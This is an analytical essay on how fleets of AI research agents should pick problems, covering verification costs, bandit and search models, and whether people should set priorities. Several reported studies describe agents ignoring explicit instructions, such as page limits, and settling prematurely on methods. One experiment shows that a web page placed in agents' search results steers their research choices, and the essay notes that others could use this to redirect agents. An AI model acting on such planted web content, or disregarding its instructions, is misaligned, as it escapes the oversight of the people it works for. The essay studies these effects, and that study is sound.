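The effort needed to check results can reverse the ranking of two projects. In the budget of 100 units, the long shot had an expected value of 1.0 per unit and the incremental project 0.8, but neither figure included checking. Suppose an automatic test uses 0.1 units to check the incremental result, while experts need 10 units to check a claimed breakthrough.

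| Project | Running cost | Average checking cost | Expected payoff per unit | The same, if running costs fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental, automatic test | 1 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 4.0 |
| Long shot, experts check every attempt | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Long shot, experts check 30% of attempts | 10 | 3 | 0.77 | 2.5 |
| Long shot, proof checker | 10 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.1 |

If the agent claims success every time and experts check every claim, the incremental project comes out ahead. The third row assumes a filter that discards 70% of attempts without losing any real successes, which puts the long shot slightly ahead again. Aletheia's checker discarded about that share, although nobody knows how many good answers it discarded.

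The last column shows what happens as agents get cheaper. Running costs fall, but experts' time costs as much as before, so the incremental project becomes a much better choice than any long shot that needs experts. A long shot with a proof checker gains the most. Cheaper agents therefore strengthen the case for incremental work in medicine but weaken it in mathematics.

This argument works only if the incremental results take little effort to check. If each one took an expert 1 unit of effort to check, their payoff would fall to 0.40 per unit, below even the long shot that experts check every time. Ten thousand minor papers could take more reviewing time than a few bold claims. Google DeepMind wants governments to fund more laboratories, including automated ones, and reviewers to use agents too. It doesn't conclude that agents should be less ambitious.

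### Two open-ended research questions

Supporters of incremental work can also point to how agents behave when a question has no quick test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate credit for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

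They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They had also surveyed the literature, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But they tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the models' internal workings held no useful signal. One of the original researchers called that conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed tests.

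The agents also made little use of the good criticism they had. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the researchers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, even though the agents had instructions to respect it.

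To check whether the model or its software caused the failure, the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a realistic dataset, but it still ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The result holds for two models, but the team could not test Anthropic's strongest, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this kind of research. Models released since then may do better, though the only evidence so far is indirect. In Epoch AI's November tests, none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees.

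*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) covers only two questions, a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Two members of the team acknowledge that they were already known to have a position on whether AI will soon automate its own development. They published the reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation. They also expect rapid progress wherever success is easy to verify.

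The studies are better evidence for giving agents verifiable problems than for giving them incremental ones. Neither question was a long shot, since human researchers had produced a paper on each within months. The agents found them hard because neither had a clear test of success. A famous conjecture is much less likely to be solved, but once someone has stated it in Lean, an agent can at least check whether it has a proof.

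### Drifting towards what is easy to measure

If agents work best where results are easy to measure, the people who run them may stop asking about anything else. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, call this the McNamara fallacy. An institution measures what is easy to measure, disregards the rest, then presumes that the rest is unimportant, and finally that it doesn't exist. Bisht and colleagues think AI pushes science in this direction because training and search need numerical scores and plenty of data. Scientists start with the tool and look for problems that suit it, when they should start with what their field needs.

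One example is the solid electrolyte, the material that would carry charged particles through a new type of battery. Existing AI systems can propose materials with almost any property a user specifies. Conductivity is an obvious choice because it gives a clear number. But a highly conductive material may break down where it touches the electrodes, or be impossible to manufacture in bulk. The system doesn't judge which of these problems is holding the field back, so someone else has to. A laboratory could produce correct, easily confirmed improvements in conductivity every month and get no closer to a working battery.

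Bisht and colleagues largely exempt mathematics because a proof checker responds within seconds, but Tao gives a reason not to exempt it completely. In the past, solving a hard problem usually also produced new techniques, trained students and improved understanding, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress. An agent that aims only to raise that number can do so without producing those other benefits. Aletheia's 50 correct but pointless answers are a small example.

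Supporters of incremental work can reply that a problem can be both measurable and important. Bloom had criticised using the whole Erdős list to test AI because so many of its problems were minor. For the set of 68, Bloom kept only problems that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Earlier tests had mostly used problems whose answer is an object that a program can check, such as a graph. Stating the conjectures in Lean let Bloom also include general claims, so the need for a quick check excluded far fewer important problems.

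GPT-6 Astra's two successes show that such problems are not hopeless. In further attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more, including the first problem on the list, which dates from 1931. The problem is to determine how large the numbers in a set must become if no two of its subsets have the same sum, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Solutions to the obscure problems cost less, but one of these five may well be worth more than dozens of them.

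The reply depends on having someone like Bloom choose the problems. Bloom calls the selection personal and subjective, and seven of the 68 problems concern a single favourite topic. The reply is also harder to apply to batteries. A laboratory could decide that stability matters more than conductivity and have its agents work on stability, but each score would then come from a slow physical test, and the agents would lose much of the quick feedback that made incremental problems attractive.

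## The case for spreading many agents across a portfolio

An organisation that runs a thousand agents can put some on long shots and others on incremental problems, then judge the portfolio by its total output. People who favour this approach think the number of agents on each project matters much more than how bold any one agent is. *Building AI Research Fleets*, an essay on automating AI safety research, treats automation as a problem of coordinating many agents. It describes a scenario in which thousands of agents run in parallel and almost all of their attempts fail.

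Splitting the effort doesn't always help, though. Suppose the laboratory with a budget of 100 units spends half of it on incremental projects and half on long shots. Its 50 incremental projects have an expected value of 40, and its 5 long shots have an expected value of 50. The total of 90 is more than the 80 from incremental projects alone, but less than the 100 from long shots alone. When payoffs add up and the laboratory knows the odds, no mixture has a higher expected value than spending the whole budget on the better kind of project. The mixture does make it very unlikely that the laboratory ends up with nothing, which may be reason enough to split the budget if the laboratory has to justify its funding every year.

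The arguments for splitting agents across projects are stronger when a laboratory can use early results to decide where to put its later effort. They are also stronger when the tenth agent on a project adds less than the first, as is usually the case.

### Exploration and exploitation

The standard model of learning while choosing is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and must decide which lever to pull next. Each pull earns some money and gives information about that machine's payout rate. *Exploitation* means using the best option known so far, and *exploration* means trying options of unknown value. A gambler who only exploits may never find the best machine, and one who only explores will keep trying other machines even after finding it.

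Suppose a laboratory has an old method that produces 0.6 useful results a week. A new method has a 30% chance of producing 1 result every week and a 70% chance of never producing any, and a week's trial will show which. The new method would produce only 0.3 results next week on average, so a laboratory that cared only about next week would keep the old one. But the trial risks only one week, and if the new method works, the laboratory can use it every week from then on.

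Exploration is worth more to a laboratory that will keep using what it finds. Suppose each week counts for 90% as much as the week before. Keeping the old method forever is then worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, while trying the new method first is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 6 = 6.78, so the trial is worthwhile. If each week counted for only 50% as much as the one before, the old method would be worth 1.2 and the trial 1.02, so the trial would not be worthwhile.

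In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins proved that, under certain conditions, the gambler can give each machine a score that depends on that machine alone, and should always play the one with the highest score. This score, the *Gittins index*, is the steady payment per round that would be as good to take from the start as trying the machine first and being free to switch to the payment later. For the new method, the index λ satisfies λ = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × λ, which gives 0.81. The laboratory should therefore try the new method if its old one yields less than 0.81 results a week, even though the new method's average is 0.3. If each week counts for half as much as the one before, the index falls to 0.46.

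Gittins's proof assumes that the gambler plays one machine at a time, that a machine doesn't change while nobody plays it, and that results from one machine reveal nothing about the others. It also assumes that switching machines carries no penalty and that the game never ends, with each round counting for a fixed fraction of the one before. Research with AI agents breaks most of these assumptions. A laboratory runs many agents at once, and a failed proof of one conjecture may contain a lemma that helps with another. A problem can also change while the laboratory isn't working on it, because a rival may solve it or a better model may make it easy. The prospect of a better model can be a good reason to wait, but the index doesn't account for it.

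Nobody should expect to calculate a Gittins index for a real research programme, but the model behind it is still useful for separating two kinds of long shot. Trying an unproven method that could speed up a hundred later projects has value well beyond the first result. An isolated conjecture that nobody will build on is worth attempting only if its own odds and payoff justify it.

### Why organisations explore too little

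*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) argues that organisations that learn from experience tend to drift towards exploitation, because its rewards are more certain, arrive sooner and go to the part of the organisation that did the work. The organisation therefore gets better at what it already does, which raises the rewards for doing more of it. Eventually it may be so skilled at an inferior method that a better one it has hardly practised looks worse when tried.

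The same could happen to a group of agents even if none of them is cautious. If a manager shifts computing each month towards the projects with the best records, incremental projects will get it because they produce results first. With the budget of 100 units, the manager would usually see about 80 successes from incremental projects and none from long shots, even though the long shots had the higher expected value. A laboratory that wants long shots in its portfolio therefore has to protect their share of the budget for a while, even if its early results favour incremental projects.

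March also simulated how an organisation loses its variety of opinion. In the simulation, 50 people hold beliefs about 30 true-or-false statements, and the organisation has a "code" of official beliefs about the same statements. People gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the organisation updates the code to match the majority view of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agrees, but some of the shared beliefs may be false. The final beliefs were more accurate when people adopted the code slowly, because the organisation could improve the code only by learning from people who disagreed with it. They were most accurate when the organisation also updated the code quickly.

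Agents that read a common file of findings before each decision resemble people who adopt the code very quickly. They avoid repeating one another's mistakes, but they may also stop producing the disagreements that would correct the file. The model gives a reason to let some agents work for a while without reading the file, but it can't be used to decide how much a laboratory's agents should share, because its simulated facts have nothing to do with real research.

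### Which project to try first

The calculation changes when several projects serve the same purpose and the laboratory will use only the best result. Weitzman (1979) calls this Pandora's problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Pandora has a set of closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize, and has to pay to open each one. She must decide which box to open next and when to stop and keep the best prize found so far.

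Suppose Pandora already has a prize worth *z*. A new box with a prize worth *X* improves on it by *X* − *z* if *X* is larger, and otherwise adds nothing. The expected improvement is therefore E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)], where E means the average over everything the box might contain. The box's *reservation value* is the *z* at which this improvement exactly equals the cost *c* of opening the box:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

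Opening a box is worth the cost only if Pandora's best prize so far is worth less than the box's reservation value, *z*. Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and to stop once the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every closed box.

For a project that yields *R* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, the expected improvement is *p*(*R* − *z*). Setting this equal to *c* gives *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*.

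| Project | Cost | Chance of success | Payoff | Expected net value | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1 | 1.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 33.3 |
| Incremental | 1 | 80% | 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The laboratory should try the long shot first, even though its expected net value is lower. If the laboratory starts with the incremental project, it will want to try the long shot afterwards whether or not the first project succeeds, so it always ends up doing both. If it starts with the long shot, there is a 1.5% chance of a success so valuable that the incremental project becomes unnecessary. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey, gives the same explanation for a similar example, in which the searcher opens the riskier box first because they learn more from it about what to do next.

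Starting with the long shot gains only 0.015 in this example, with an expected net value of 1.091 compared with 1.076 for the other order. The difference is the cost of the incremental project multiplied by the 1.5% chance of skipping it. Weitzman's own example has a similarly small gain. A company can develop a technology called alpha, which will save it either 55 or 100, or one called omega, which has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop, and would be worth 55.5 by itself, compared with 19.7 for omega. Even so, starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

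The order matters more when there are many long shots. If the laboratory had fifty like the one in the table, then under the rule, it would turn to the incremental project only if all fifty failed. There is a 53% chance that at least one would succeed. This is a good argument for starting with long shots, which Weitzman calls "prime candidates for early investigation", but it applies only under fairly strict conditions.

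### When the long shot should wait

A laboratory that can fund only one of the two projects should choose the incremental one, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. The reservation value is a guide to which project to try first when the laboratory can go on to try others, so it can mislead a laboratory with a tight budget or deadline. It also doesn't apply to projects whose payoffs add up, because success with one is then no reason to cancel another.

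The ranking is also very sensitive to the odds. If the long shot's chance of success were 1% instead of 1.5%, its reservation value would be 0 and it would only break even. At 1.01%, its reservation value would be 0.99, which is enough to put it ahead of the incremental project. A difference of a hundredth of a percentage point can therefore move a project from last place to first, and nobody can estimate a long shot's odds that precisely.

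Weitzman assumes that the boxes are independent. If fifty long shots all rely on the same doubtful idea, each failure makes the rest less likely to succeed, and the laboratory should give up sooner. But Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that a rule of the same form is still optimal for a large class of ways in which a searcher might learn during the search. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, changes a different assumption by letting Pandora take a box without looking inside, as a laboratory does when it adopts a promising method without testing it. This may change both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop.

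The most important assumption for agents is that Pandora opens one box at a time. Suppose the fifty long shots and the incremental project take a month each. A laboratory with enough agents could run all 51 in the same month, but it would pay for all of them, including those an early success would have made unnecessary.

| How the laboratory runs the projects | Expected net value | Longest possible search |
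|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 18.0 | 51 months |
| Ten long shots at a time, then the incremental project | 15.5 | 6 months |
| All at once | 2.8 | 1 month |

Running batches of ten keeps most of the expected gain and finishes within half a year, while running everything at once loses most of that gain. A laboratory racing competitors might still prefer to run everything at once, since these figures don't include any losses from delay.

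Several agents working on a single task also use tokens less efficiently than one agent does. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Working in parallel, the four could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents achieves only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens.

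### Dividing agents between rival approaches

Philosophers of science have studied how a community should divide its effort between rival approaches to the same problem. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, points out that a community may do better if some members work on an approach that everyone considers less likely to be right.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that approach A is right, a 30% chance that approach B is right, and a 10% chance that neither is. Each agent on the right approach has an independent 10% chance of finding the answer, so *n* agents find it with probability 1 − 0.9^n. If 20 agents all work on A, they succeed with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.9^20), or 53%. If 13 work on A and 7 on B, the probability rises to 60%.

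| Agents on A | Agents on B | Chance of success | The same, if B has the 60% chance and A the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 53% | 26% |
| 18 | 2 | 57% | 37% |
| 13 | 7 | 60% | 54% |
| 10 | 10 | 59% | 59% |

The first seven agents should all work on A. The eighth should go to B, where it would add 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.9 on A, which already has seven agents. The exact split doesn't matter much, since even dividing the agents equally loses only about two points. Leaving B with no agents is a worse mistake, especially if the laboratory has misjudged which approach is better.

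Scientists who asked only which approach was more likely to be right would all choose A. Kitcher argues that a desire for credit can lead them to a better division, because a scientist on a crowded approach has many rivals for the prize. In the example, suppose the prize is equally likely to go to any agent on the approach that succeeds. With all 20 on A, each has a 2.6% chance of winning it. An agent that moves to B alone has a 3% chance, so it gains by moving. Once two agents are on B, no one else gains by moving. Competition for credit therefore raises the group's chance of success from 53% to 57%, a little over half of the way to 60%.

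In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) uses the same kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A second discovery is worth little to society, so society benefits when the reward system leads scientists to take this into account in choosing what to work on.

AI agents don't normally compete for prizes, so they have no incentive to leave the crowded approach. But a laboratory that owns all 20 agents can split them up without a prize, by assigning 13 to A and 7 to B.

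The laboratory must then decide how much the agents should tell one another. Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, simulated scientists who choose between two treatments, test the one they think is better and share the results with their contacts. When everyone sees every result, a few unlucky early results can lead the whole community to abandon the better treatment, and since nobody tests it again, they never discover the mistake. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right. Making the scientists stubborn had a similar effect, but very stubborn scientists with few connections could stay divided for too long.

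Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and the correct explanation did not return until the 1980s. But *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that poor communication helps only in a narrow range of the model's settings, where the two treatments are hard to tell apart. Agents working on an approach whose results are clear lose little by sharing everything.

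Rzhetsky and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery*, compared research strategies for a whole field. They represented biomedical knowledge as a network in which each discovery links two molecules or other entities, and used millions of papers and patents from 30 years to infer how scientists choose the next link. Scientists mostly worked close to molecules that were already important, and became more conservative over time. The researchers then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network. The usual strategy was efficient when a field was young, but in a mature field riskier strategies found new links with far fewer experiments. Publishing failures also sped up discovery substantially, because scientists no longer repeated them. The simulations measured discovery by counting new links, which is crude because some links matter far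 more than others.

Publishing failures is much easier for agents than for people, because a developer can save everything an agent does. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes agent teams that organise themselves instead of following a central planner. The design is partly a response to existing systems' struggle to keep several lines of research going and remember which directions have failed. But the ulcer study was also a published failure, and it misled a field for decades. A record containing only "B failed" could mislead agents in the same way. They need to know what the earlier agent tried, and how thoroughly, before they can tell whether B deserves another attempt.

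### Why copies of one model crowd together

Human scientists spread across different problems partly by accident, because they have different teachers, equipment and enthusiasms. Copies of one model, given the same information, tend to judge the same project to be best, and then they all choose it.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* reports an extreme case of agents making the same choice. When 40 copies of one Claude model each named a number from 1 to 100, all 40 said 37. When they chose among twelve of the site's own programmes of work, all 40 chose the same one. One copy explained that it had picked something it could finish and check in a single night. That is a sensible reason for one agent, but if every agent follows it, the other eleven programmes get no work. Instances of Claude build the website and ran the experiment, so it is weak evidence about research agents in general.

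Telling the copies to be different only partly solved the problem. When Artificial Wasteland asked another 40 copies for a number that few others would give, many looked for something random in their surroundings and found a session identifier. The identifier was the same for all of them, and 18 turned it into 60. Copies that knew their surroundings were shared tried to avoid the obvious answer, but nine of them chose 58 and another nine chose 86. Only a source of randomness that differed from copy to copy, such as a private token, spread them out about as well as dice would.

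The agents in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors had the same tendency. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent in one team a different research direction to start from, and gave the other team none. To track how varied the ideas were over time, they had Claude sort them into eleven families of methods. The team without directions quickly concentrated on a few families, such as training a model on its own answers. The team with directions stayed more varied, improved faster and reached a higher final score. There was only one team of each kind, so luck could explain some of the difference.

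The directions worked best when they were vague. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse. The pool was itself full of similar ideas, and many that sounded good turned out to be useless. An agent with only a broad direction could drop an idea after an early failure and try something else nearby. This suggests that whoever manages a portfolio should give each agent a different broad direction and let it choose its own experiments.

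Wen and colleagues conclude that it is debatable whether agents need research taste "or just diversity". Their experiment supports this only for problems with a good scoring metric, which let the agents see which of their varied ideas had worked. When an expert needs a week to assess each idea, a laboratory can't test them all and needs taste to choose which to try.

Other studies differ on how alike separate runs are. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that independent reruns of automated safety research ended up with the same strategies and the same kinds of failure. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of one agent on one task often stall at quite different scores. Both findings could be true, since two agents may carry out the same strategy with very different success. Extra copies would then help more with execution than with finding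 a new strategy.

The most direct measurement of crowding among projects comes from *Many agents, few projects*, a study by the research group Averroes Labs, summarised in *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026). The group let 120 agents each choose their own AI safety project. The agents' choices were as concentrated as if there had been only about 60 equally popular projects to choose from. With a weighted random draw, the choices were as spread out as if there had been about 890 such projects.

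For a group of 120 agents, this fifteenfold difference shrinks to about twofold. If the agents picked at random from 60 equally popular projects, they would cover about 52 of them. If they picked from 890, they would cover about 112. The advantage grows with the number of agents. Ten thousand agents would cover all 60 projects in the smaller pool and practically all 890 in the larger one.

### Choosing a project by weighted draw

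Averroes Labs published its method as a letter to AI agents. An agent first divides its field into five to ten distinct options and lists two or three example projects under each. It then weights each option by how much promising work the examples suggest. Next it runs a line of code that draws one option at random, with the weights as probabilities. It repeats the process within that option until it reaches a single question it could test with a first experiment.

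The agent has to use real random numbers, since models can't reliably choose at random on their own. It also shouldn't lower an option's weight for seeming crowded, because copies that all made the same correction could crowd somewhere else, as the copies that converged on 58 and 86 did. Listing the options is not enough by itself, because agents that listed them and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help.

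Agents that each choose an approach at random can do almost as well as they would under a planned division of labour. In the example with approaches A and B, suppose each of the 20 agents picks A with probability two-thirds and B with probability one-third, the same as each approach's chance of being right. Without communicating, the agents would succeed 59.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best planned split. The result is this close partly because there happen to be 20 agents. With only seven, all of them should work on A, and a random draw would send some to B. With 200, the best split is about 103 to 97, and the draw would leave too many on A. Agents that know roughly how many others are choosing could adjust for this, though nothing in the letter requires it.

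Each draw also sends some agents to projects they consider worse than their favourite. Fantl says Averroes Labs could not measure how much is lost this way. The group is therefore relying on judgment when it says the loss is usually worth accepting in a crowded field, and whether it is right depends heavily on how much a second agent adds to a project.

If one agent is enough to finish a project, a second adds nothing, and the 120 agents would complete about 52 favourites or 112 drawn projects. The draw is then better as long as a drawn project is worth at least 46% as much as a favourite on average. If each agent instead has only a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, a second agent on the same project nearly doubles the chance of solving it. The agents would then solve about 10.9 favourites or 11.9 drawn projects, and a drawn project would have to be worth at least 91% as much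 as a favourite on average for the draw to be better.

Spreading out is therefore most useful for incremental problems, where duplicate work is mostly wasted. It makes sense for several agents to attempt the same long shot if their attempts differ enough. A laboratory with an important long shot might keep all its agents on that problem and use the draw to choose their approaches. The extra agents would help much less if they were "testing slight variations of the same approach", as in the scenario in *Building AI Research Fleets*.

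### Getting agents to use the draw

A laboratory that runs all the agents can put the method in their instructions or assign research directions itself. The letter is mainly for agents that work for different owners and can't see one another's choices. Averroes Labs wanted these agents to find the letter when they searched the web for advice, so it tested about 50 versions on roughly 5,300 agents running on six Claude and GPT models. It placed a link in the agents' search results and recorded how many opened the letter and ran the draw.

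The title made the biggest difference. When it told agents to draw their project at random, 4 of 20 GPT-6 Astra agents did so, compared with 15 of 16 when it promised advice on picking a good project when many agents are picking at once. Agents often ignored direct orders, and OpenAI's agents tended to reply that a web page had no authority over their task. Agents were also less likely to use the method when the letter asked them to pass it on to other agents. Among agents running Anthropic's Opus model, 29 of 105 used the method when the letter included that request, compared with 56 of 105 when it didn't.

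Adoption also depended on what the agents were looking for. Ten of the 16 OpenAI agents told to look for advice for AI agents ran the draw, but none of the 16 told to look for general research advice did. Agents doing a literature review seldom used the letter. None of the 221 OpenAI agents in this group opened it, and 18 of the 70 running Opus ran the draw. When agents found the study itself, only 1 of 28 ran the draw, but 26 of 28 did once the group added a link to the letter.

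These rates would probably be much lower on the open web, because the experimenters made sure the letter appeared in the search results. Several of the groups were also small. Still, the large effect of the title shows that a stranger's web page can change how an agent chooses its research. Averroes Labs used this to spread agents out, but a company or a government could write a similar page to draw them towards projects it prefers.

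## The case for leaving the choice of problem to people

If a web page can change what thousands of agents study, its author has some power over research priorities and can remain anonymous. People who want humans to choose the problems want a named person or institution to make that choice. Humans still set the research agendas at the leading AI companies, so the disagreement is about whether they should continue to as agents get better at setting them.

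### What a result is worth

A project's chance of success is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows it, but how much its success would matter depends partly on people's values. Suppose a charity can fund a treatment that might save a few hundred children a year from a rare disease, or one that might relieve the back pain of millions of adults. With better forecasts, the charity would know more about how likely each treatment is to work and how many people it would help, but it would still have to decide how to weigh a child's life against years of pain.

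The choice between long shots and incremental problems can depend on this weighting. With the budget of 100 units, the long shots no longer came out ahead if a success was worth 400 instead of 500, and no experiment can show which figure is right. An agent that chooses projects has to use some figure, and if nobody supplies one, it will default to whatever its training happened to reward.

The argument is weaker where everyone already agrees on the goal, as in a team that wants a faster sorting algorithm. People could also state their values once and let agents apply them to thousands of projects. So the argument is a good one for having people decide what matters, but not for having them pick every project.

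Supporters of human choice also argue that because research can harm people who had no part in it, those people should have some say in it, or at least someone to hold responsible. A director who backs a harmful project can lose their job or have to explain the decision to a committee. An agent faces neither consequence because it has no career to protect. That is an advantage in the case for giving agents long shots, but it also means that nobody is accountable for a project no person chose.

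### The dispute over weaknesses in cryptography

A project can have great scientific value and still seriously harm people who have no part in it. Cryptography protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. A fast way to solve one of them would be impressive mathematics, but it could also expose millions of people to theft.

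On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are, because neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems (Johnson, 2026). VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

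Accounts of what the government did next conflict. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. Reuters reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). The joint statement mentions neither a request nor a pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that by 8 December the NSA was disputing reports that it had requested a pause.

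The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, and the statement cites the argument with approval. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, but not slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies add that early discovery gives defenders time to act. The companies have an interest in continuing the research, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

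To see what the two sides disagree about, suppose one of the long shots in the 100-unit budget is a cryptography project that takes 10 units and has a 2% chance of producing a result with a value of 500. Each success has a 20% chance of leaking before defenders can respond, and a leak would do 1,000 in harm to other people.

| What the calculation includes | Expected payoff per unit |
|---|---|
| Scientific value only | 1.0 |
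| Also a 20% chance of a leak | 0.6 |
| Also a 30% chance that attackers would otherwise find the weakness themselves | 1.2 |

The risk of a leak makes the long shot worse than an incremental project, which yields 0.8 per unit. But if attackers might have found the same weakness anyway, and an early warning would stop them, the long shot is worth more than it first appeared. In this example, discovery protects the public overall if a leak is less likely than an independent discovery by attackers. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, which is a worry about leaks, while Goldwasser's argument is about independent discovery. An agent that ranked projects by scientific value alone would value the long shot at 1.0 whether the officials or Goldwasser were right.

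The people who made the decisions in this dispute were mostly not the ones who would bear the consequences. VandeHei writes that the companies and the government kept the matter secret for months. They may have had good reason, since announcing a weakness can help attackers, but bank customers had no say in whether the research went ahead. Leaving the choice to people still leaves open which people should decide, and a small group that decides in secret isn't very accountable.

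### Learning to choose and guiding the work

Researchers who stop choosing problems may also lose the skill, and students may never acquire it. *The Research Guide* (Samsonau and Pearce, 2026) argues for a new profession to teach people to do research before or outside a doctorate. In an ordinary school laboratory, the teacher fixes the question, the method and the expected result in advance, so students get no practice in the judgment that research requires. A research guide would help a student find a question that is neither trivial nor impossibly broad, explain the reasoning that experts usually leave unspoken when they work on open problems, and gradually withdraw the help.

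Samsonau and Pearce write about teaching and don't measure what happens to researchers who let AI choose their problems. Still, if people learn to frame questions through guided practice, a doctoral student whose agents produce a list of projects every morning will get less of that practice. A student whose agents only run the experiments might get more, because they could try twenty questions in the time one used to take. The worry about lost skill is therefore a reason for researchers to keep choosing problems, but not to keep doing all the other work by hand.

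Some supporters of human choice want researchers to guide agents throughout a project instead of only reviewing the result. An exploratory project has no fixed end point, and an early decision affects everything that follows. If an agent makes 20 important decisions, and the researcher would have accepted each with 95% probability, the chance that the researcher would have accepted all 20 is only 36%. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper may not notice where the project changed direction or what the agent never tried. In the personas project that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues studied, a researcher who checked in on the first day could have told the agent to keep exploring instead of settling on a method so early.

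But a decision the researcher would have rejected can still be right. Scientists often find something better than what they were looking for. In Anthropic's test of research detours, the best model often had a better idea than the researcher, at least at the moments the company selected. Close guidance that keeps an agent from wasting a week can also keep it from following an idea the researcher would have missed.

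### A preference oracle for robot navigation

A laboratory could try to keep a researcher's judgment in a project without consulting them on every decision. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for research on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot has to cross a room full of obstacles, and the system looks for training methods that still work when the room is more crowded than in training. An earlier version, which proposed and ran experiments by itself, drifted into small refinements of its best result.

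The new system has a *preference oracle* called kkanbu, which stores one researcher's views, values and patterns of reasoning as a graph of linked statements. When an agent queries it, the oracle finds the relevant part of the graph and answers in the researcher's voice, with a confidence score. It is the only component allowed to make subjective judgments. Agents consult it on what to search for in the literature, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results and what to pursue next. Other agents write the code, run the experiments and fix errors.

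Before training starts, the system also records on a card why it is running each experiment, what it expects and what result would prove it wrong. After the run, it adds the outcome and its interpretation to the same card. Nobody can change the original entries at that point, so the system can't rewrite a failed prediction to match the result.

Zhang and colleagues tested what the oracle contributed by running the system across eleven lines of research, once with the oracle and once without it. Neither version drifted, and both disproved about three-quarters of their own hypotheses. The version without the oracle produced the best trained controller, but only the version with it explored ways to improve a finished controller without retraining. The oracle also carried lessons from one line of research to another, while the version without it kept rediscovering them.

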